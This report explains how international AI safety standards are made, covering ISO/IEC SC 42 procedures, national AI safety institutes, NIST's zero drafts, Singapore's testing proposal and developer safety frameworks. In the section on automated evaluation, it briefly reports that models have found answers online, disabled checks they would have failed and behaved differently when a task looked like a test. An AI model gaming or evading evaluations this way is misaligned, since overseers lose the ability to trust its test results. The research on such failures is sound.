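# Who sets international AI safety standards, and how national AI safety institutes take part

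## What counts as an AI safety standard, and who can make one?

An AI safety standard is a reusable document that tells organisations how to test an artificial intelligence system, manage its risks or limit them. Engineers have long had standards for shipping containers and medical devices, but those for AI are recent. Demand for them grew after late 2022, when companies began to sell large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and write software. Governments worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because such a model might help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. To act on that worry, they need an agreed way to find out what a model can do.

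No single body has the job of writing these documents. Several kinds take part:

- Standards organisations draft, vote on and publish standards under formal procedures. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the engineers' association IEEE.
- National institutes are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI and advise their governments. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart started at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026.
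- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, links the institutes or equivalent bodies of nine countries and the European Union.
- Regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, enforce binding rules.
- Intergovernmental organisations, such as the OECD and the United Nations, are where governments negotiate shared principles.
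- Developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the models and write safety policies of their own.
- Private evaluators, such as the research group METR, test models that other organisations have built.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

ISO/IEC Guide 2, the vocabulary shared by ISO and IEC, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, but not necessarily unanimity. A test protocol on a laboratory's website is not a standard in this sense, even if it is good and widely used.

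The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli define an international standard much more broadly, as any rule from an expert body that prescribes, in law or only in effect, the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), their summary of their work in The Regulatory Review, describes fields in which one private organisation has no serious rival, so the rules it publishes become the global rules. The International Accounting Standards Board writes financial reporting rules that govern companies in more than a hundred countries. ISO and IEC together produce 85 percent of international standards for manufactured goods.

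Which definition is better depends on the purpose. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi compare both and choose the narrow one because the broad one covers too many kinds of document to analyse. The narrow definition is sensible for sorting documents but less helpful for finding out who has influence, as their own evidence suggests. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and report that industry consortia and national institutes now publish guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that often work like formal standards in practice. These bodies also move faster than ISO and are closer to the developers. One of their texts could become the default reference even without a formal vote. Lawmakers, contract writers and auditors would then cite it unless they had a reason to cite another.

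People often use "standard" loosely for several neighbouring kinds of document.

| Document | Who issues it | Where its authority comes from | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A standards organisation | Consensus and formal approval | Nobody, until a law or contract cites it |
| Guideline | An agency or institute | The issuer's own standing | Nobody |
| Regulation | A legislature or regulator | Law | Everyone in the jurisdiction whom it covers |
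| Benchmark | Researchers, companies or consortia | Other testers' willingness to use it | Nobody |
| Safety framework | An AI developer | The company's own decision | The developer, which can usually revise it |

The row for guidelines causes the most confusion, partly because NIST has "standards" in its name. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 presentation, distinguishes the voluntary guidelines NIST regularly issues from standards in the Guide 2 sense. Unlike the guidelines, those standards require consensus and approval by a recognised body. NIST can revise a guideline on its own authority, but an ISO standard changes only when ISO's members agree.

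Standards and regulations also overlap. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade defines a standard as voluntary and calls the mandatory equivalent a technical regulation. Under Guide 2, a standard may be voluntary or mandatory, as the Standards Alliance's trade handbook *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022) notes. Under both definitions, once a regulation cites a standard as a requirement, compliance becomes mandatory even though the standard's wording hasn't changed.

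A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. It is used within an evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Usage of these terms is unsettled. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole exercise. A standard can prescribe how to choose and run benchmarks without containing any test items itself. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that a consortium such as MLCommons could supply the benchmarks, while a formal standard describes the process around them.

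A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The policy may be strict, but the developer that must follow it also wrote it.

### What a standard can fix

Some standards define terms, such as "AI system", or methods of measurement, such as how to run a test. Others set out the steps an organisation takes to manage risk. A standard can also set the threshold at which a risk is too great. Agreement gets harder in roughly that order.

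NIST has ranked topics by how ready they are for standardisation. Its most urgent group, which it considers ready now, includes terminology and methods for testing and evaluation. Test datasets and energy use need more scientific work first, and interpretability (explaining why a model produced a given output) needs a lot of groundwork. None of NIST's examples is a limit on acceptable risk.

Measurement is easier to agree on because a shared method leaves each government free to decide what to do about the result. The Network's members include the United States, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore, whose approaches to regulating AI have little in common. In their July 2026 document, the members still agreed on how an evaluator should define what is being measured, record the settings, keep full logs and report uncertainty. They left out how to interpret the results.

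The agreement covers only tests that software grades automatically, mostly tests of capability. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with the model than with, for example, an internet search. These omissions matter because an uplift study gives much more direct evidence of whether a model would help an attacker than a multiple-choice score does. Measurement also involves judgement. The Network warns that deciding to automate grading can lead evaluators to test what software can score rather than what they wanted to know.

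Even agreeing on vocabulary takes time. NIST's presentation lists four overlapping but different official definitions of AI, from its own risk framework, ISO and IEC, the OECD and an American statute. In August 2026, NIST was still asking the public, through *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

Process standards come next in difficulty. The leading example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an organisation to show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data and communicate with customers, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025). Independent auditors can check compliance. A bank and a chatbot company can each comply in their own way, and the standard does not go out of date whenever a new model appears. For that reason, Roberts and Ziosi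 think formal standards organisations should concentrate on standards of this type. But two companies can follow the same process and accept very different levels of risk. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees observed that standards work tends to define proper procedure without addressing the substantive ethical question.

National differences cause problems when a standard sets a threshold. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of the American four-fifths rule, a test for discrimination in hiring. If an employer selects 50 percent of applicants from the most successful group, the rule treats a rate below 40 percent for a protected group as a possible sign of discrimination. According to one interviewee, a system that followed a standard built on this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom, because British equality law differs. Similar problems arise with older technologies.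 The Standards Alliance handbook accepts that a country with serious air pollution may legitimately set a stricter limit on car emissions than its neighbours do. To limit how much help a model may give somebody planning a cyberattack, governments would also have to weigh a benefit against a danger, and there is no technical reason for them all to weigh these the same way.

### From research to enforcement

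Automated evaluation of language models is an example of a test method that is moving towards becoming part of the law but is still far from it. An evaluator gives a model a fixed set of tasks, a program (often another language model) grades the answers, and the evaluator reports a score with a margin of error.

Research comes first, and universities, national institutes and private evaluators all do it. Much of it is about how test scores can mislead. Models have found answers online or disabled checks they would have failed, and some behave differently when the wording of a task suggests a test. Researchers then try to get these findings into official drafts. In March 2026, for example, a Princeton University group sent the US institute its work on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

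The draft was a guideline written by a national institute. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments for 60 days, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. CAISI had discussed the subject with Network members and companies in San Diego the month before, and according to NIST (2026) the preliminary consensus from that meeting reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. This is the American agency's account of its own influence, but the Network's July document partly supports it by openly building on the American draft. The document also draws on the Starter Kit, a testing guide from Singapore. Ten members had by then put their names to a common method, but it was still not a standard in the narrow sense.

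A text becomes a standard only when a standards organisation adopts it. Singapore has proposed one that covers much of the same ground as the Starter Kit. The proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is on assessing the quality and safety of systems that generate text from a text prompt. Two Singaporean agencies, IMDA and EnterpriseSG, described it in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) as the first international standard of its kind, and said that it builds on the Starter Kit. Calling it an international standard was slightly premature. Voting on whether to open the project closed on 10 June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, and work began that September. By June 2026 ISO listed a working-group draft on which members had not yet voted. ISO also lists the document as a technical specification, a form that, as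 Roberts and Ziosi note, it uses where technical consensus does not yet exist.

National standards bodies vote at this step, with one vote per country. The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, holds the United States' vote, and NIST describes government agencies as one group of stakeholders among many. A national institute can therefore write the most detailed text on a test and have no vote on the standard that follows. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, so one begun in September 2025 would be published between spring 2027 and autumn 2028.

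A finished standard gains force when a legislature or regulator cites it in a rule or a buyer writes it into a contract. The ICC urges governments to cite standards in both legislation and their own purchasing. The EU has gone further and asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for its AI Act, with a legal advantage for companies that follow them.

Testing laboratories, auditors and certifiers check compliance with standards. This work is called conformity assessment, which ITU's *Conformity Assessment* defines, following ISO and IEC, as demonstrating that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. ITU sees a stronger case for making it compulsory where health or safety is at stake. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts test results or certificates from another, so a company doesn't have to repeat the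 assessment in every market.

This step does not yet suit AI well. Developers change their models so often that a certificate may lose its value soon after a company receives it, and some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees would rather certify the organisation than the model. NIST lists conformity assessment among the topics that need more work before standardisation. The missing threshold is also a problem here. The published scope of ISO/IEC 42119-8 mentions requirements, guidance and ways to interpret results, but no pass mark. An auditor could use such a document to confirm that a laboratory ran the test properly, but the law or the contract would have to determine whether the model is safe enough to sell.

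Regulators and courts can enforce a standard, and so can a customer who can refuse to pay. Most national institutes cannot. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had technical staff and a safety mandate but no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office was the exception because it evaluates models and regulates the market.

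At almost every step, one body adopts a text that another has written, and it usually has other options. A regulator could wait for ISO, cite the American guideline or write its own rule. A developer that sells in thirty countries could adopt whichever method its largest customers ask for, and the formal vote on a standard might come only after that method was already in regular use. This leaves open which of these bodies the others follow.

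## What have the formal standards organisations produced for AI?

ISO and IEC do most of their AI work in one committee, SC 42. It belongs to JTC 1, the joint committee in which the two organisations write standards for information technology. JTC 1 created SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and the committee first met in April 2018. ANSI, which holds the American vote in ISO, runs SC 42's secretariat. An American, Wael Diab, has chaired the committee from the start, and ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027. Experts write the drafts in working groups, and convenors from other countries lead most of these groups. In November 2024 the convenors came from eleven countries, including China.

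The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members, six published documents and 22 under development. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating members and another 25 observing countries. By June 2026 ISO listed 43 published documents and 49 under development.

Twelve of the 43 deal with data quality or big data. Most of the others cover general topics such as terminology, bias, robustness and the life cycle of an AI system. No published title mentions generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but several draft titles do, including guidance on the risks of generative systems (ISO/IEC TS 25568). Another draft, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But 23 of the 49 drafts were still at the proposal or working-draft stage, and no title on either list refers to frontier or general-purpose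 AI.

### From proposal to publication

Each country has one vote in SC 42. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their Directives, the rulebook for all their committees.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to pass | Set period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | Two-thirds of those voting, and experts from at least five countries | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
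| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Consensus in the group | None |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft | Consensus, as the chair judges it | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | The same as at enquiry | 6 weeks |
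| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | No vote | 6 weeks |

The comment period and the three votes take 38 weeks in total if each runs for its default length. Most of a project's time therefore goes on drafting and on answering comments, since a committee has to respond to every one. The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although an international standard can get one extension of up to a year. On 5 October 2026, this single deadline replaced a choice of several tracks, a change that ISO (2026) had announced to its committees that May.

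Abstentions don't count as votes, so if only participating members vote at the enquiry stage, the limit on votes against means that three-quarters of the votes counted must be in favour. A vote against counts at that stage only if it comes with technical comments, so a country that thinks a text tolerates too much risk has to object on technical grounds. Before the enquiry stage, the committee's leadership decides whether consensus exists. It must try to resolve sustained opposition from an important interest, but the opponents can appeal and have no veto.

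ISO and IEC also have quicker routes to publication. The chair can skip the committee stage, and a text that passes its enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. A committee can also publish a technical specification, which needs one eight-week ballot and approval from two-thirds of the participating members voting. Singapore's proposal on testing text generators is following this route. For urgent needs, a committee can use a publicly available specification, which needs only a simple majority and can be an existing document from an outside organisation. Both kinds of specification carry less authority than a standard, because ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject.

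### The four main texts, and what a certificate proves

SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, its leading process standard, in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its AI work. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess and treat risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

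ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on one part of that work, risk management, by applying the general risk management standard, ISO 31000, to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a research memo from Oxford (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), describes its recommendations. Top management is ultimately responsible for managing risk, and a separate body provides oversight. Before assessing risks, the organisation decides how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how it will account for several risks occurring together. It then identifies risks, analyses them, compares the results with its criteria and acts on them. It should also collect public information about comparable systems on the market.

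ISO/IEC 42005 is also guidance. It explains how and when to assess a particular AI system's impact on individuals, groups and society, and what to record. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. It was published in 2025, more than a year after 42001, so the earliest certificates were issued before it.

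Suppose a frontier developer holds a 42001 certificate, and its own policy forbids releasing a model that could break into a well-defended company network without human help. An auditor can ask who set that limit and who may change it. The auditor can also check whether qualified staff tested the model before release, and what managers did when a result looked worrying. The certificate shows that an outside body found a working system for managing AI, within a stated scope and at a certain date. A company that skips its own tests under commercial pressure should have trouble keeping its certificate.

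The auditor examines the management system and does not test whether the model can attack a network, so the certificate does not show that the model is below the limit or that the limit is low enough. If the developer's testers used poor prompts and underestimated the model, their records could be complete and their conclusion still wrong. The certificate also covers the organisation rather than a version of the model, so it remains valid when a more capable model replaces the one on sale during the audit. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic among the companies that have begun to use 42001, but a customer who wants to know what Anthropic's latest model can do would still need its evaluation results.

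### ITU and IEEE

ITU is a United Nations agency whose members are governments. Companies and universities can also join and contribute to the technical work, but governments have the final say on texts with regulatory implications. ITU calls its standards "recommendations". Roberts and Ziosi note that those on AI mostly deal with its use in telecommunications networks. There is also some work on sectors such as health.

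IEEE is a professional association in which countries have no vote. Depending on the project, the voters are individual experts or organisations such as companies. At least 75 percent of the ballot group must return a vote, and 75 percent of those voting yes or no must approve. IEEE has published a standard on dealing with bias, IEEE 7003, and is drafting another, P3419, on criteria for evaluating large language models. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also mentions IEEE 7000, which helps engineers identify the values at stake in a design and trace them through development. Among IEEE's projects, P3395, on safeguards for AI models, comes closest to addressing frontier risk. IEEE lists malicious use and "rogue AI" among the risks P3395 addresses, but the text is still a draft and describes its applications only in general terms.

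ISO, IEC and ITU coordinate their work more than they write standards together. In February 2026, for example, ISO (2026) circulated a list of each body's recently proposed projects so that committees could see where their work might overlap. SC 42 also has formal liaisons with outside organisations, including ITU, IEEE, the OECD, the European Commission and MLCommons. These organisations can propose projects and nominate experts but cannot vote. MLCommons reports that two documents in the committee's series on AI testing now refer to its benchmarks. The European Commission, which houses the AI Office, is on the liaison list, but the Network and the other national institutes are not.

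### The gap at the frontier

Roberts and Ziosi base their preference for process standards on a distinction between well-understood "trailing-edge" problems and "leading-edge" problems, for which methods are still changing. They would leave leading-edge problems to national institutes and industry consortia, and would have ISO and IEC build partnerships with both. They consider the current links with the institutes weak.

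The evidence comes from a single case, bias in language models. Researchers have studied bias for years and know several ways to reduce it in a system that sorts job applicants into accepted and rejected. Existing standards largely assume systems of that kind. A language model produces open-ended text for many purposes, so it is much less clear what a fair result would be. Even if standards for bias in language models are not ready, that does not necessarily mean tests for biological or cyber risk are further off. Bias is hard to standardise partly because societies disagree about fairness, while hardly anybody disputes that a model should not help make a biological weapon. For dangerous capabilities, the main difficulties are measuring them and deciding how much risk to accept.

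Roberts and Ziosi also argue that the history of internet standards is a poor guide to whether newer bodies should replace ISO in AI. ISO tried to write internet standards but lost to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a newer organisation with more support. Internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work at all, whereas an AI model runs just as well if its developer ignores a safety standard. The pressure to follow one therefore has to come from outside, and governments are already used to citing ISO's standards. This also helps explain why, according to their interviews, OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from formal standards work.

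These developers wrote their own safety frameworks instead. Ziosi and colleagues compare the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards at each step of the process.

| Step | Risk-management standards | Developers' safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Define risk by likelihood and severity, and explain the choice of limit | Describe a dangerous capability, usually in words |
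| Finding risks | Use a procedure broad enough to discover new risks | Start mostly from a fixed list, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Analysing risks | Combine several methods and estimate the level of risk | Rely mainly on evaluations of the model |
| Deciding what to do | Compare the result with the limit, in some standards before and after adding safeguards | Tie the result to an action, such as adding safeguards or withholding the model |

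The frameworks are weakest on the first and third steps. A developer may report that a model has reached its "high" level for cyberattacks without saying how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. It is also unclear whether "high" means the same amount of risk for cyberattacks as for biological weapons, or at one company as at another. Aviation, by contrast, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

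On other points the frameworks go further than the standards. Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and tests more deeply when it finds them, which general risk-management standards rarely require. OpenAI provides for stress tests by outsiders, which are also rare in the standards. Some frameworks have channels for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly addresses. The memo recommends a future standard that combines the discipline of the existing standards with the specific tests and triggers of the frameworks.

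This is sensible, but the comparison rests on published documents, and the memo accepts that companies may justify their thresholds internally. The aviation figure is also hard to copy, because engineers can check it against decades of flights and component failures, and nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused with AI. A standard that required a probability too early might produce numbers that look precise but mean little. A more realistic start would be to require developers to explain how a test result bears on likelihood and severity, and how uncertain they are.

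An American project may now attempt such a standard. In June 2026 ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join it. INCITS, an ANSI-accredited committee for information technology standards, is running the project, which is called *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. The project covers the whole process of managing frontier AI's risks to public safety and security, including cyber and biological threats. The work was at an early stage at the time of the call.

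ANSI did not say who had proposed the project, but its announcement quoted the head of the Frontier Model Forum in support. The Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) describes the Forum as an industry-supported non-profit that draws on its member firms' expertise. Its involvement suggests that frontier developers, or at least their association, have become more interested in formal standards than Roberts and Ziosi found them to be.

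ANSI also did not say whether the text is meant for SC 42. INCITS's AI committee is already linked to SC 42 as its American mirror committee, the group that prepares the national position, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*. ANSI could propose the framework to SC 42 as new work. The proposal would then need two-thirds of the votes, as well as experts from at least five countries. Until SC 42 accepts it, the framework is an American project with no international standing.

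### Too slow, and too close to industry?

Critics say formal standards work is slow and dominated by large companies. The record supports the first complaint. SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management system standard in October 2019 and had an approved project a year later, but the standard, 42001, did not appear until December 2023. ChatGPT was released while it was being developed. A technical report on functional safety took from April 2020 to 2024. The new 36-month limit will stop projects from dragging on, but three years is still longer than some of the models a standard would cover have been on the market.

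Some of the delay comes from letting more people take part. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described newcomers who could not attend regularly and reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed. One interviewee thought it took more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. A small expert group would be faster, but people would have much less reason to trust an ISO standard written that way.

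The evidence on industry influence is more mixed. In the United States, companies are prominent in preparing the national position. INCITS's list of participants includes IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, and its *AI* names officers from Google, Accenture and Microsoft. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies also place experts on several countries' committees, which lets one company influence more than one vote. Another said that well-paid specialists spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. ITU's report gives the same 80-hour figure, possibly from the same interview, so the figure should be treated as one person's impression, not a measurement.

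Companies do not vote in ISO, so a firm that wanted to push a text through would need the support of many national bodies. The voting rules are a weaker safeguard than they appear, because members from poorer countries often abstain. If 25 of the 45 participating members abstained on a new proposal, 14 votes would be enough to approve it. The companies' main advantage probably comes earlier, in the working groups, where whoever has time to write the draft decides what everyone else comments on. That advantage would be even larger for a standard on frontier models, because the developers know the most about them. The developers would also be helping to write rules for themselves.

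Defenders of the process reply that it gives standards a legitimacy that a consortium cannot. They have a good argument in trade law, because the World Trade Organization encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards. The ISO/IEC procedures follow the WTO's principles for writing such standards, which include openness and impartiality. So far this has not led many companies to use the AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described adoption as low, and ITU calls it the exception. Companies have other guidance to choose from, and few laws or customers require them to use the ISO standards.

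The other argument for SC 42 is that it includes China. The Network has no Chinese member, whereas China's national standards body votes in SC 42 and a Chinese expert was leading one of its working groups in 2024. Chinese and American specialists therefore negotiate over the same drafts. This does not mean that Chinese developers comply with the resulting standards, or that the two governments see the committee as neutral. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST said its aims included American leadership in AI standards and combating the growing influence of adversaries. If ANSI did take the frontier framework to SC 42, China could send experts to help redraft it and would have a vote on the result.

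## How do national institutes get their work into international standards?

National institutes know a lot about advanced AI because their staff test the models. But they have no vote in SC 42 and no liaison with it, so their work has to reach an international standard through somebody else. NIST, the parent agency of the US institute, is writing drafts to hand to a standards organisation. Singapore has proposed a project to ISO through its national standards body. The British institute gives away software that other testers use, which spreads its methods without going through a standards committee.

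### Powers, money and access

The institutes differ greatly in size, and only one of the bodies below can punish a developer. The resources listed for the smaller institutes are from their early years.

| Body | Where it sits | Can it compel developers? | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes, under the AI Act | More than 100 staff, many not testers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology ministry | No | $80–90 million a year, over 100 technical staff |
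| US CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | No | $10 million a year, under a third of the UK's staff |
| Singapore | A university research centre | No | S$50 million over five years |
| Canada | Industry ministry | No | C$50 million over five years |
| Japan | A public IT agency | No | A few dozen staff at most |
| Korea | A public research institute | No | A few dozen staff at most |
| France | A grouping of four existing public bodies | No | Staff of those bodies |

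The AI Office can enforce rules because the AI Act gives the European Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models, and the Office exercises them. It can demand information and evaluate a model, and the developer may have to pay a fine. Other governments created their institutes to advise. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described the new body's job as informing policy and supplying technical tools for regulation, while others did the regulating. In 2025 the American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted a place that could say whether a model was safe, but added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Korea has its own AI law, but a ministry enforces it, not the country's institute.

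An institute without legal powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The British and American institutes have the best-documented access of this kind, and more of the British institute's findings are public. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The US institute may have reported flaws privately, but outsiders deciding whose methods to copy can judge only by what is public.

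The British institute's budget comes to between $80 million and $90 million, judging by two press comparisons with its US counterpart. The Associated Press puts the US budget at about an eighth of the British one, counting only the $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the US budget to $15 million a year. It says the British institute has almost six times as much.

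### NIST's zero drafts

A zero draft is a preliminary version of a standard that NIST writes before a standards organisation opens a project on the subject. NIST began the pilot after hearing two complaints that are hard to deal with together. AI standards take too long to write, and too few kinds of expert help to write them. The procedure has four steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to take first, how broad each should be and what existing work to use.
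2. For each topic it chooses, NIST publishes a concept paper that outlines a direction for the standard.
3. After comments on the paper, NIST writes an initial draft and revises it through further rounds of comment.
4. NIST submits the result to a standards organisation as a proposal for a formal project.

The pilot covers two topics. The first draft, on documentation, came out in July 2026, and NIST took comments on it until 16 September. It provides templates for describing a model or a dataset to the public, with lists of what a description should or could include. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) points out that the templates could help organisations too small to design their own. The other topic is testing, evaluation, verification and validation. By the end of July, NIST had published only an outline of its draft on this topic,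 which will offer a general framework rather than focus on specific test methods.

NIST adjusted both topics to avoid overlap with existing projects. It put aside two others for now: a map of the layers of technology behind an AI application, and methods for labelling synthetic content. The pilot deals with documentation and terminology, so it will not produce a test for whether a model can help somebody attack a power grid.

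NIST has not said which standards organisation will receive the drafts. If NIST wants to reach SC 42, INCITS is the most likely recipient, because its AI committee prepares the American position there. ANSI could then propose the text as a new international project, and if SC 42 accepted it, other countries' experts could rewrite it. NIST expects its drafts to change during the formal process.

It is too early to know whether the method saves time. NIST had the project's web page up by March 2025, and its first draft took until July 2026. If NIST submits that draft in early 2027 and ISO takes its usual 18 to 36 months, the standard will appear between mid-2028 and early 2030. A thorough draft could shorten the working group stage, which has no fixed length, but it will save little time if the group starts again. There is a stronger case that the method widens participation, because anyone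 can email comments to NIST without joining a committee or attending its meetings for years.

### Singapore's proposal

Singapore built testing tools before it proposed a standard to ISO. Its digital agency, IMDA, produced the AI Verify Toolkit and then the Starter Kit. It also set up the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where companies try out this kind of testing on real products. W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) lists all three as foundations of the proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8.

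According to the proposal, which the British standards body BSI posted for comment, testers use too many different methods and developers want common ones. SC 42 already had two projects on testing, but they apply to all types of AI system and offer little help with a chatbot, whose possible answers have no fixed range. The new document would cover benchmarking and red teaming, but only red teaming through prompts. It would not cover data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.

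The proposal cites two joint tests by the institutes' network, in November 2024 and February 2025, and a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute as evidence of established practice. It also names two free testing tools, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. Work from several institutes has therefore reached SC 42 as part of one country's proposal.

The proposal deliberately leaves out numbers, such as how many prompts a tester must use. One laboratory could try 50 prompts and another 5,000, and both could comply. This makes the text easier to agree on but weakens one of the standard's main aims, which is to make results easier to compare between organisations and countries, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

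The project was seven months old when SC 42 considered it at its plenary meeting in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended, including delegations from the United States, Britain and China. In June ISO still listed the project at its first stage after registration, and no ballot on the text appears to have followed. According to the German standards body DIN, SC 42 shares the working group with the committee for software engineering. MLCommons is also contributing to the project.

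Singapore's route is more direct than NIST's because Enterprise Singapore, which presented the proposal with IMDA, is both a state agency and the national standards body. NIST has to persuade a private organisation to put its text forward. Singapore also used the plenary to run workshops for its South-East Asian neighbours on AI standards and how to apply them. In a committee where each country has one vote, a small state that helps others take part may win support that its size alone would not bring.

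### Software that others adopt

In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. A tester supplies the tasks, a way of prompting the model or letting it use tools, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the model and keeps a log. The independent testers METR and Epoch AI use it.

A testing tool like Inspect spreads because it saves work. A laboratory that adopts it can rerun tests written by other users, and also takes on the institute's way of structuring tests and recording results. Once enough testers do this, a committee that wants to describe existing practice will be describing the institute's choices too. Singapore's proposal, which mentions Inspect, is a small example.

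Inspect, the British institute's software, does not specify which dangers to test for or how bad a result must be before a developer should hold back a model. Two laboratories can use it with tasks of very different difficulty and get scores that can't be compared. The institute can also change the software whenever it likes, so a regulator would probably be reluctant to require its use. A regulator could more easily require test records with certain contents, which Inspect users could produce easily.

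Institutes can also spread their methods through guidance and government purchasing. NIST reports that the US institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. If federal buyers ask for tests that follow the institute's methods, suppliers will have a commercial reason to adopt them, even if ISO has published nothing on the subject.

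The institute's newest guideline could matter more. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) The draft covers human uplift studies, which the Network left out of its July document, so it has a good chance of becoming the starting point for other institutes, though whether they will want to follow it depends partly on what they think of its author.

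### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Under President Biden, leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump's administration kept the testing but changed the institute's purpose. NIST (2025) described the renamed institute, CAISI, as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. Its new mandate also includes resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

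The second change was mostly in wording. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI became CAISSI. Its mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly the same as the 2025 one. It includes unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, studies of foreign models, and the aim of dominating standards.

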